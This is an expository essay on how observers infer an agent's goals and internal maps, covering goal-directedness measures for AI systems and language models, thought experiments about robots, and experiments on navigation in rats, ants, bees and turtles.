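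In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models the situation, because its choices lead to different states. But if falling in has the same utility by every route, every pattern of behaviour achieves the same average utility. The most random pattern is a coin toss, so the score is 0. The score can rise above 0 only if the observer decides that something else matters, such as how soon the mouse falls in. Their mouse-sized stone also scores 0, because it cannot move and its only option is fully predictable.

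Their argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or only stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the piece for another or offering cheese that the mouse can't eat until tomorrow. But one can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and there will always be some detail that no experiment has varied.

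One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. A simulated agent on a windy four-by-ten grid had to reach a rewarded area while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to several, the best possible agent scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more ways of behaving succeeded. They also used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

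The observer therefore has to choose how finely to describe the outcomes, because the measure doesn't determine this. The result is still not a matter of opinion, since two people who agree on the goal, the agent's options, what it senses and how the maze works will calculate the same score, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed for a train. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, because they don't consider such measures misguided and mainly want researchers to be open about their assumptions. But a score that depends on which outcomes the observer chose can't establish that the mouse wants cheese and not just food.

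They raise a more practical difficulty with two mice that move at the same time and respond to each other. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing the other, or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the diagrams the measure is based on do not allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

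Rajcic and Søgaard do not expect to find goals by looking inside the agent either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks do not encode goals, because networks can do the same task with very different connection strengths, and the researchers did not examine what the networks' activity represented during the task.

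### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose to separate these by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the agent's capabilities − random result)

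With +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse averages 0.6 and a random mouse averages 0. If the mouse has a perfect sense of smell, it could average 1, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. If its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, 0.6 is the best it can do, so its goal-directedness is 1. The maximum-entropy measure is 0.28 bits in both cases, unless the observer knows about the poor nose and builds it into her model.

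Everitt and colleagues tested this on language models in a simulated world of blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks. The models could measure the blocks, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. The researchers separately asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well during the main task.

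All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. In a related task, one model measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Prompting a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced.

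Rajcic and Søgaard say that this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. It gives no answer for them, because the formula divides zero by zero when full use of an agent's capabilities gets it no further than acting at random. That seems right, since there is nothing to measure in such cases.

Controlling for capability does not help with granularity, since Everitt and colleagues measure effort towards a goal stated in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring blocks carefully. The method also treats performance on the small task as the limit of what a model can do, so a model that was equally careless in both tasks would appear fully goal-directed.

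### When the agent's model differs from the world

Even an agent that is trying hard to reach its goal can mislead an observer about what that goal is if its map differs from the observer's. When robot B drives to the empty corner where the dock used to be, its path is the same whether it is looking for the dock with a wrong map or heading for the corner with a correct one.

Bellot and colleagues prove how much an observer can infer about such an agent. They assume that the agent always chooses what its internal model predicts will be best, and that the model correctly predicts the results of every decision available in the agent's familiar environment. They call an agent with such a model "grounded" in that environment. Even though the observer has complete data on those decisions and their results, she may be unable to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes, because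 two models can make the same predictions about the familiar environment but different predictions about the changed one.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for patients whose blood pressure varies. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at one level. The table gives the success rates that two possible internal models predict.

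| | Familiar patients, both models | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, and both lead the system to choose B in the familiar environment. For the new patients, model 1 still leads it to choose B, but model 2 leads it to choose A.

The observer can narrow the possibilities a little. Of the familiar patients, 40 per cent already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A for half, and any grounded model must match those rates. For the other 60 per cent, the model may predict anything about what the drug would do. At one extreme, it predicts that A would work for all of them and B for none, making B 40 percentage points worse than A overall. At the other extreme, B is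 80 points better. If more than two-thirds of the familiar patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would have been better in every grounded model and the observer could have ruled out A.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out either choice, however much data she has. She can also infer less if the model may be slightly wrong about the familiar patients. With the error Bellot and colleagues use as an illustration, the system might believe B is up to 55 points worse.

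So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. But the system might be pursuing its own notion of health, which only resembles the doctors' measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, she again can infer nothing about the system's choice in the new environment from its behaviour in the familiar one. If she knows that at least 90 per cent of patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure are also healthy by the system's, she can conclude that the system considers B at most 64 points worse.

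These limits apply to people who can only watch an agent. Researchers who can decode an artificial agent's internal map can judge its moves against that map instead of their own. Without that access, observers can still watch the agent in several environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range of possible models shrinks when the agent is grounded in several environments and the observer has data from all of them.

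### The robot that shot at blue things

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) uses a thought experiment to show what a change of environment can reveal. A robot moves forward, sweeps its camera and fires a laser at whatever looks blue enough in the image. Anyone watching would say its goal is to destroy blue objects.

Someone then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect. Next, someone fits a lens that reverses the colours in the camera image. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. "Destroys blue objects" predicted the robot's behaviour well in its original surroundings but fails in both tests, whereas "shoots at whatever its camera registers as blue" predicts its behaviour in all three situations. Like moving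 the cheese to the west, the hologram and the lens create situations in which the two descriptions make different predictions.

Failure alone doesn't show that the robot lacked the goal. A hunter who shoots at a wooden decoy is still hunting ducks, but he stops once he learns what it is. Alexander therefore supposes that the robot also has a module with human-level intelligence, and that someone teaches it exactly how holograms work. The robot keeps shooting the hologram because the program that controls the laser doesn't use this knowledge. He concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything, and that the goal of destroying blue objects belonged to its designers.

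In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves like Alexander's but has a goal and a model. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot would shoot the hologram too, because its model is wrong and it never corrects the model. Shooting the hologram therefore shows that a robot is not using an accurate model to get rid of blue objects, but it doesn't show whether the robot has a bad model or none.

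## How experimenters test whether an animal has an internal map

Biologists who study navigation face the difficulty that Wei Dai's robot illustrates, since an animal with a poor map and an animal with none may go to the same wrong place. They cannot read the animal's program, so they identify a simpler mechanism that would produce the same behaviour, then arrange a situation in which that mechanism and a map would send the animal to different places. Such a test rules out only the mechanisms its designers thought of, so disputes about maps in animals are mostly about what else could explain the result.

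### Tolman's sunburst maze

In the 1940s many psychologists were behaviourists, who held that an animal learns only which response to make to which stimulus. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learn where things are, and in 1948 he called this knowledge a "cognitive map". His best-known evidence was an experiment he had published with two colleagues in 1946, which *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reconstructs in detail.

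Rats learned to cross a platform and follow a path with several right-angled turns to some food. After five full runs each, they found the path blocked, the food box gone and 18 new paths radiating from the platform. One of these pointed almost straight at where the food had been. A rat that had learned only a series of turns would have had no reason to prefer it. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) ran to the end of that one. Tolman's team counted only 12 of the paths, so about four rats would have taken this one by chance.

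Very few experimenters have replicated this result. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments with mazes of this kind, including the original, and sorted them by the path the animals preferred.

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the blocked path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with nothing special about it | 13% |
| Towards or away from a light or other visual cue | 6% |
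| The outermost path | 6% |

Critics of Tolman's 1946 experiment have usually attributed its result to a lamp behind the food, the only light in the room, because a rat could have run towards it. Later experimenters moved the lamp, and their rats almost never followed it. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning* reports, however, that people in a virtual copy of the maze consistently either kept to the route they had learned or headed for the light. Duvelle and Grieves think the lamp is unlikely to explain Tolman's result, though nobody can now rule it out, and they found no other single difference between the experiments that explains it.

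An animal can know the layout of a maze and still not take the shortcut. In another virtual version of the sunburst maze, the group that took the shortcut most often was no better at pointing towards the goal than the groups that did not take it, and people drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whichever path they had chosen. The test also requires a new path, but new surroundings make rats anxious or curious, and then they may not be trying to reach the food. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze is a poor test for internal maps. They don't conclude that rats lack such maps, because other evidence supports them.

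### Other ways to take a shortcut

Bennett (1996) argued in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* that even if an animal reliably took shortcuts, this would not show that it had a map until experimenters had excluded three simpler explanations.

The animal may have travelled the route before, which is hard to rule out for a wild animal that nobody has followed since birth. It may be using path integration, summing its own movements to keep a running estimate of the direction and distance to a starting point. Or it may recognise a familiar landmark near the goal from a new angle, walk straight to it, and find the goal from there as usual.

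Bennett applied the third explanation to a 1986 experiment by the biologist James Gould, who reported that honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites they had previously reached only from the hive. Other groups either failed to repeat the result or succeeded only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other. Bennett gave the same explanation for chimpanzees that watched an experimenter hide food around an enclosure and later collected it by a shorter route than the experimenter's. He found no study of any species, including humans, that had ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks, and he recommended that biologists stop using the term "cognitive map".

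Tracking technology has since made the first explanation easier to rule out. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, discusses a study that tracked fruit bats from their first flight, so the researchers knew where each bat had been. The bats took new shortcuts within their home ranges and from outside them. But a complete flight record doesn't show what a bat could see or recognise on the way, so by itself it can't rule out Bennett's third explanation.

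An animal with a map also has to recognise landmarks to tell where on the map it is, so recognising landmarks doesn't rule out having a map. Bennett's alternative to a map is that the animal goes directly towards something it recognises at the goal. Experimenters can test this by releasing an animal where it can see nothing near the goal, as several of the honeybee experiments tried to do.

### Place cells

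An experimenter can also look for the map in the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fired mainly when the rat was in one part of its enclosure. Different cells, now called place cells, fire in different parts, so someone who records from enough of them can work out where the rat is. A place cell often keeps firing in its usual place after the experimenter removes some of the landmarks, which suggests that it isn't responding to any single landmark. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus holds the cognitive map, and May-Britt and Edvard Moser later found related cells that fire when the rat is at regularly spaced points.

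These recordings show that a rat's brain carries information about the rat's position, but not that the rat uses this information to choose its route. An experimenter who reads the position from the recordings could, like the supervisor with her floor plan, have a map that nobody is using to navigate. *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers have only a limited understanding of how the brain turns place-cell activity into movement.

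Interfering with place cells gives better evidence that an animal uses them. In 2015 Gaetan de Lavilléon, Karim Benchenane and colleagues waited until mice were asleep and stimulated a reward pathway in the brain whenever a particular place cell fired. When the mice woke, they went to the place that the cell stood for, although they had never been rewarded there. The stimulation could not have had this effect if the cell's firing were only a by-product of being in that place. The mouse evidently uses these cells, though whether they together amount to a map depends on what one requires of a map.

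The sunburst maze has produced less helpful evidence. Duvelle and Grieves know of no one who has recorded place cells in it. One team recorded head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way. In 16 sessions with four rats, the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, but the rats took an average of 5.5 wrong paths. A rat can therefore fail to find the shortcut even when its head-direction signal is stable.

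In another study, the experimenter damaged the hippocampus of some rats before training and of others after it. The first group chose paths at random, while the second still preferred the shortcut. This would make sense if the hippocampus builds the map but isn't needed to use it. However, the shortcut was also next to the training path, so the rats may have chosen it for that reason rather than by using a map. In a second experiment, most of the rats preferred the path on the other side of the training path.

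### How a desert ant gets home

Path integration is part of nearly every alternative to a map, and the desert ant *Cataglyphis* is the standard example. It wanders over bare ground looking for dead insects, often for more than a hundred metres, and when it finds one it runs almost straight back to a nest entrance it cannot see.

To do this, the ant needs a direction and a distance for each stretch of its walk. It gets the direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It measures distance largely by its own steps, as Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf showed in 2006. They let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to some food, then put some on stilts made of pig bristle and shortened the legs of others. The ants on stilts ran about 15 metres before they began looking for the nest, and those with shortened legs ran less than 6. Both groups had apparently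 taken about as many steps as on the way out.

The calculation amounts to adding up the stretches and reversing the result:

home vector = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where each s is one stretch, with its length and direction. Suppose that an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its home vector is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, a straight run of 50 metres. However winding the journey was, the ant has to store only the current total, which is two numbers.

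If someone now picks up the ant and puts it down 20 metres further east, it runs 50 metres in the same direction as before, stops 20 metres east of the nest, and searches there in widening loops. Displaced desert ants do this on open ground. An ant that had recognised its new position on a map would have corrected for the move. The result shows that the ant wasn't using a map to guide that run, but it may still have one, because bare ground has few cues that would let it recognise its new position.

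The ant's total represents where the nest is relative to the ant, which is more than a bacterium's receptors do. It can also be wrong, as it is after the displacement. It represents only that relation, not where other places are relative to each other. Unlike robot B, which stopped at the empty spot, the ant then tries other places.

### Displaced honeybees

Moving a honeybee at first seems to have the same result. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the method. Experimenters train a bee to fly to a feeder several hundred metres from the hive. They catch it as it is about to leave for home, carry it in a dark box to another part of the area it has explored, and fit it with a small transponder that a radar can follow. The bee then flies the direction and distance that would have taken it from the feeder to the hive. Early experimenters, who had no such radar, saw the bees set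 off in the wrong direction and took this as evidence that bees have no map.

Radar showed that after finishing the useless flight and searching for a while, the bees flew straight to the hive, or first to the feeder and then to the hive, from places where they could see neither. Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, concluded that bees meet two essential criteria for a map-like spatial memory, because they can set a course from anywhere in their familiar area and can choose between at least two goals.

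*No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes an artificial neural network built to show that a bee could navigate without a map. The network combines path integration with a separate memory for each landmark. A motivation network influences which memories are active, so choosing between two goals need not involve a map. In this kind of explanation, the bee stores an instruction such as "fly north-east for 100 metres" with its view of each landmark. A lost bee that recognises two landmarks flies the average of the two instructions, without any memory of how one landmark relates to the other.

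A bee following stored compass instructions uses the sun as its compass. Because the sun moves across the sky, the bee has to correct for the time of day with an internal clock. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, used this to test whether bees fly home by such instructions or by the layout of the ground. They anaesthetised bees for six hours, which delays the clock. Bees relying on stored instructions should then fly the wrong way, while the delay should make no difference to bees relying on the layout of the ground.

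| | Untreated bees | Clock-shifted bees |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, mean direction of the initial flight | 322° | 24° |
| First experiment, bees that got home | 11 of 13 | 19 of 24 |
| Second experiment, mean direction of the initial flight | 271° | 276° |
| Second experiment, bees that got home | 7 of 8 | 10 of 12 |

In the first experiment, the release site had no prominent landmarks. The treated bees set off about 60 degrees off the untreated bees' direction, as expected from a delayed clock. They then got home about as often as the untreated bees, with no detectable difference in time or distance. In the second experiment, a row of bushes was in view, and neither group set off in the wrong direction.

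The numbers are small. The researchers calculated that "no effect" predicted the homing rates 3.5 times better than the hypothesis that the effect could be anything from none to disastrous. It predicted them only 1.05 times better than the hypothesis that the treatment lowered the success rate by at most 20 per cent, which is hardly evidence at all. The experiment therefore cannot exclude a modest effect. But an error of 60 degrees in every stored instruction ought to have had a large effect, so the result counts heavily against homing by the sun.

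Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) objected in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* that the experiment had tested only one alternative to a map. An insect can also remember how the scene looked when it was facing home. In a new place it can turn until what it sees best matches the remembered scene, and that direction will often lead roughly towards home. This requires neither a compass nor a map. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the resolution of a bee's eyes and found that, at two of the release sites, the direction that best matched the view from the feeder was close to the direction of the hive.

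They also suggested that the anaesthetic might have erased the home vector without affecting the clock, in which case the bees' initial flights were not clock-shifted. At least 8 of the 24 treated bees in the first experiment, and 7 of the 12 in the second, had first flown towards the feeder they knew. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* replies in effect that other work has shown that the anaesthetic slows or even stops the bees' clock, but such a drug might also erase a home vector.

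Both reconstructed release sites belong to the second experiment, where bees could see bushes. In the first, the skyline rose by no more than 2 degrees, about the limit of what a bee can make out, so view-matching would have to rely mainly on patterns on the ground. Cheung and colleagues say that bees have views of these patterns too, but left them out of their reconstruction. The right reading seems to be the one that Fred Dyer, a biologist who signed their letter, gave Scientific American. He said the work was good evidence against bees using the sun to add up vectors, but he wasn't convinced that they have a map.

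The dispute is now about what a bee expects to see. A forager that has found food tells other bees in the hive its direction and distance by performing a waggle dance. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, trained a few bees to a feeder along a gravel road running north. They then caught bees that had followed the dances but never visited the feeder, and released them at the hive, beside a similar road elsewhere, or on plain grassland 185 metres from the roadside site.

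All 21 bees released at the hive flew the direction and distance indicated by the dance, as did 19 of the 24 released by the other road, but only 12 of the 21 released on the grassland did. The difference between the two remote sites was not statistically significant for these flights, but it was clear in the searches that followed, which were much straighter beside the road. Wang and colleagues re-analysed earlier data to check that bees do not follow roads regardless of the dance, and concluded that the dance leads a bee to expect the landscape the dancer flew over.

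A bee that treated the dance only as a flying instruction would have no such expectation. But the recruits had explored the area around the hive, and a bee could remember that flights north from the hive begin along a road without knowing how the road lies relative to anything else. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that bees use more than the flying instruction than that they have a map.

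The dispute is partly about the word "map", since the two sides can agree about what is in the bee's memory. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that most investigators expect a map to place several locations in a single coordinate system, from which the animal can compute a path between any two. It also describes a "vector map", which connects several fixed points by vectors without covering the whole space. Bumblebees may have what they need to form a vector map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can transfer several path-integration vectors to long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home.

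The alternatives to a map are also improving. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes a robot that uses path integration to learn to judge the distance and direction of home from what it sees. The robot's builders found signs of similar learning in recorded honeybee flights, but say that confirming the cause will take specific experiments. A bee with this ability could fly home from many places it had never started from. It would have more difficulty flying from those places to a second feeder, unless it had also learned a separate set of vectors for the feeder.

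As of 2026, nobody had ruled out every combination of stored views and vectors as an explanation, but the bees had done several things that the older map-free models did not predict. Flights between two places away from the hive, over ground where the bee has no stored vector and no useful view, would be more informative than further flights home.

### Turtles and magnetic coordinates

Young loggerhead turtles cross an ocean without visible landmarks, but they can sense the Earth's magnetic field. The field's strength and its inclination, the angle at which it meets the Earth's surface, both vary from place to place. A turtle could use this variation in two ways.

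A turtle could treat combinations of magnetic field strength and inclination as signposts, each prompting it to swim in a particular direction. A turtle with ten signposts would need ten such rules, but it would not need to know how the ten places lie relative to one another.

A turtle could also treat the inclination and strength of the Earth's magnetic field as coordinates. Suppose that, in an imaginary sea, inclination rises by 1 degree for every 100 kilometres north and strength rises by 1 unit for every 100 kilometres east. The turtle's feeding ground has an inclination of 60 degrees and a strength of 50 units. If the turtle now senses 57 degrees and 52 units, it could work out that the feeding ground is 300 kilometres north and 200 kilometres west, even if it has never sensed this combination before. In real seas, the directions in which inclination and strength change are seldom at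 right angles. In some regions they are nearly the same, which makes positions hard to tell apart.

In 2001, Kenneth Lohmann and colleagues tethered turtle hatchlings in a tank surrounded by coils that reproduced the magnetic fields of different places along the turtles' migration. The hatchlings swam roughly east-southeast in the field of northern Florida, south in a field from near Portugal, and west-northwest in one from the southern part of their Atlantic migration. Each direction would help keep a turtle inside the circular current that carries it around the North Atlantic. The hatchlings had never been in the sea, so they must have inherited these responses. An inherited tendency to swim in a particular direction in each field is enough to explain the results, without an internal map.

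Older turtles behave more as if they were using a map, but they could also be following a gradient. In 2004 the same laboratory caught young green turtles at a feeding ground in Florida and exposed each to the magnetic field of a place about 340 kilometres to the north or south. Those in the northern field swam south and those in the southern field swam north, as if to return. A turtle could do this without a map of the coast if it remembered one coordinate, the field's inclination at the feeding ground, and swam south whenever the present inclination was steeper and north whenever it was shallower.

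Any such explanation works only if a turtle can learn the magnetic values of a place, and Kayla Goforth, Lohmann and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that turtles can. They kept young loggerheads for equal times in two magnetic fields, each copied from a place in the ocean, and fed them in only one. Captive turtles that expect food lift their heads, open their mouths and paddle about, a behavior the researchers call a turtle dance. When tested without food, the turtles danced more in the field where they had eaten. Radio-frequency fields disturbed the turtles' magnetic compass in a separate test but did not affect the dancing, so the turtles' senses of place and direction probably rely on different mechanisms.

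The dance shows that a turtle recognises the magnetic field that goes with food, but it doesn't indicate a direction. The turtle would need to recognise the field whether it used it as a learned signpost or as the first entry in a set of coordinates. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to expose a trained turtle to the field of a place it had never been, off to one side of the feeding place as well as north or south of it, and see whether it swam the right way.

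*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that when experimenters displace migrating birds, experienced migrants change course and head for their usual destination, while birds on their first migration continue in the same compass direction as before. Experience therefore adds something to an inherited direction, though it is less certain that it adds a set of coordinates.

### Robots that make the same mistake as rats

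Experimenters also look for evidence of a map in an animal's errors. They hide food in a corner of a rectangular box, turn the rat around until it is disoriented, and put it back. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* reports that rats, and human toddlers in a similar task, then go by the shape of the space and ignore features such as the colours of the walls. In a rectangle they are wrong half the time, even if the two ends look strikingly different, because the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite have the same shape, for example with a long wall on the left and a short one on the right.

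The proposed explanation is that the animal has a map of the shape and fits it to what it sees. A map of a rectangle fits the rectangle in two orientations, half a turn apart, so the animal picks the wrong one half the time. No simpler mechanism seemed likely to produce such a specific error.

Orazio Miglino and Henrik Hautop Lund found one using Khepera robots, which detect nearby walls with infrared sensors. They gave the robots simple neural networks that connected the sensors to the wheels. The networks had no memory, so they could not store a map. Over many generations, a program varied the connections at random and kept those that most often took the robot to the target corner. The resulting robots went mainly to the correct corner and its diagonal opposite, as rats do.

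The robots could favour two diagonally opposite corners of the rectangular box without measuring a wall or comparing two of them. A robot that reaches either long wall and follows it with the wall on its right will end up in one of those corners, so it only has to meet a long wall first. In a box twice as long as it is wide, a robot that left the centre in a straight line in a random direction would do so about 70 per cent of the time, because the long walls are closer and take up more of the view. It can do better by moving in a suitable curve.

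This means that the rats' errors don't establish that they have a map of the box, but it doesn't show that rats work as the robots do. Each robot had evolved to reach a single corner, whereas in some of the psychologist Ken Cheng's original experiments the food was in a different place on every trial. A rat that sees food in a new place, is disoriented and then looks in that place or the opposite one must remember something about the place, which a robot without memory cannot do.

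The animal may still be remembering something other than a map. In 2008, Wolfgang Stürzl, Allen Cheung and colleagues calculated that an animal matching its current view to remembered ones can make the same errors in a rectangular box, because opposite corners look alike when the walls are the strongest feature of the scene. The robot experiments showed that a map isn't the only possible explanation for the errors, and view-matching is now a serious alternative to a map as an explanation for the part of the task that the robots couldn't do.

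### Devaluing the goal

None of these experiments tests whether the animal goes somewhere because of what it will get there. A rat might have an excellent map and still run to the food box out of habit. Dickinson's lever-pressing experiment, known as outcome devaluation, tests this directly.

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the best-known version of this test in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind free, whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no food. Rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

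Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not have made one group more sluggish than the other. The final test also provided no food. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed it, tasted something it now disliked and stopped, which would show only that unpleasant results discourage pressing. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are now disgusting.

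The result depends on how much the rats have practised. Adams found in 1982 that rats which had earned food about 100 times pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats which had earned it 500 times pressed as much as before. Before the test, an observer would have seen both groups pressing levers for food, but by Dickinson's criterion only the first group was pressing for the sake of the food.

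A rat can pass this test in a small box where there is nowhere to go, so passing is not evidence of a map. Robot B would fail, however accurate its floor plan, if it still drove to the dock whenever its battery was low after learning that the dock no longer supplied power. A mutant bacterium that swims towards galactose it cannot digest seems to fail in a similar way, but the comparison is not quite fair because the bacterium has had no chance to learn that the sugar is useless.

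In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. They put food there on the eleventh day, and the next day these rats made about as few mistakes as rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had learned the maze without being fed for it, and they used what they had learned once there was food to reach. They need not have learned a map, since remembering which turn leads to which alley would have been enough.

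Devaluation can also narrow down what the goal is, which neither Dennett's stance nor a predictability score could do without new evidence. An experimenter can let a rat eat its fill of one food and then offer it two levers, one that used to deliver that food and one that used to deliver a different food. Rats typically press less on the lever for the food they have just eaten. If the rat's goal were just food, its pressing would drop equally on both levers, so the goal must be more specific. The test doesn't show whether the rat has tired of the flavour, the texture or the smell.

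## When an internal structure counts as a map of the environment

A forester can read the weather of past summers from a tree's rings. The rings respond to the weather and lie in the same order as the years, but nothing in the tree uses them to find anything out. An experimenter can read a rat's position from its place cells in much the same way. To show that the cells are a map for the rat as well as the experimenter, we need to know what a map has to do for an agent.

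### Ramsey's challenge

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, imagines a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Once she has described the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that control them, we understand the filtering, and calling any of it a representation adds nothing. William Ramsey raised the same doubt about psychology in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. His "job description challenge" requires anyone who calls an inner state a representation to show that it plays a recognisably representational role in the explanation.

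According to Morgan, Ramsey takes ordinary representations such as maps and words as his guide. They are about something, they can misrepresent it, and what they are about is relevant to what they cause. But people read ordinary maps, and we can't explain the rat by putting a smaller reader inside its head, because we would then have to explain how that reader understands maps.

Ramsey thinks that detectors fail the challenge because they work only as triggers. He accepts structural representations, which are inner models whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the environment. An agent can use such a model in place of the environment itself, as an engineer uses a scale model of a plane.

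*Representation Re-construed* responds to the challenge by explaining when it is useful for someone to attribute representations to a system. It accepts that such an attribution tells us more about the person making it than about the system. This account may explain why biologists talk as they do, but it brings us back to the example of the supervisor and her floor plan.

### Response, correspondence and use

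The least demanding criterion is that a map responds reliably to the environment. In Morgan's example, a map of the New York subway might happen to match the pattern of connections between some neurons in your brain, but it doesn't represent those neurons because they had no influence on it. Ramsey suggests that what a map represents depends on what the scientist is trying to explain. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have represented nothing definite until people began to study rats. The psychologist Randy Gallistel avoids this problem by requiring that the environment causally maintain the match between itself and the map, and that the match guide the agent's behaviour.

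The response need not pass through the agent's own senses, since an engineer could have measured the warehouse and installed robot B's plan. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, even imagine a system without senses that copes because a process inside it runs in step with its surroundings, though they add that no real system could do this for long because it couldn't correct its errors. A map therefore normally involves a reliable response, but perhaps doesn't need one.

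The second criterion is structural correspondence. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the parts of the representation, and let V be a relation between them. Let H be a relation between the things represented, and let f assign one of those things to each part. The two structures correspond if, for every pair of parts,

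V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Suppose that robot B's plan has dots for the dock, a pillar and a door, from left to right. V is the relation "left of" and H is the relation "west of". The plan corresponds to the warehouse if the dock is west of the pillar and the pillar is west of the door. If someone moves the dock to the east of the door, two of the three pairs on the plan are wrong. Under the definition, the plan then no longer corresponds to the warehouse, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat correspondence as a matter of degree.

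A control panel could respond reliably and still fail this criterion. Suppose it has one lamp for each room along a corridor, and each lamp lights when somebody is in its room. If the electrician mounted the lamps in random order, each lamp is accurate, but neighbouring lamps may not correspond to neighbouring rooms.

The second criterion is too weak, because most things meet it. Some crickets have hearing organs that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Artiga supposes that one cell in such an organ is either on or off, and fires 50 times faster when on. If the bat's call has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise, then "50 times faster" in the cell corresponds to "20,000 times higher" outside it. The cell therefore has a structural correspondence with the world, even though it is only an on-off detector.

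The third criterion is therefore that the agent uses the correspondence. We can test this by changing how well the relations match and seeing whether the agent does better or worse. If a drug made the cricket's cell fire 100 times faster when on, the cricket would escape from bats just as well as before, because it uses the cell's two states but not the relation between them.

Something that looks like a map can fail this test. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. One hypothesis is that this arrangement only saves energy by keeping the connections between cells short. If so, Artiga argues, the animal would see just as well if some of the cells were moved but kept the same connections.

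A bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar passes the test. If someone paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there learn to associate pink with nectar, and do badly once the paint is gone. Bees near a field of sunflowers do better because their association matches a lasting connection between yellow and nectar. But such an association may be only two linked detectors, which few people would call a map.

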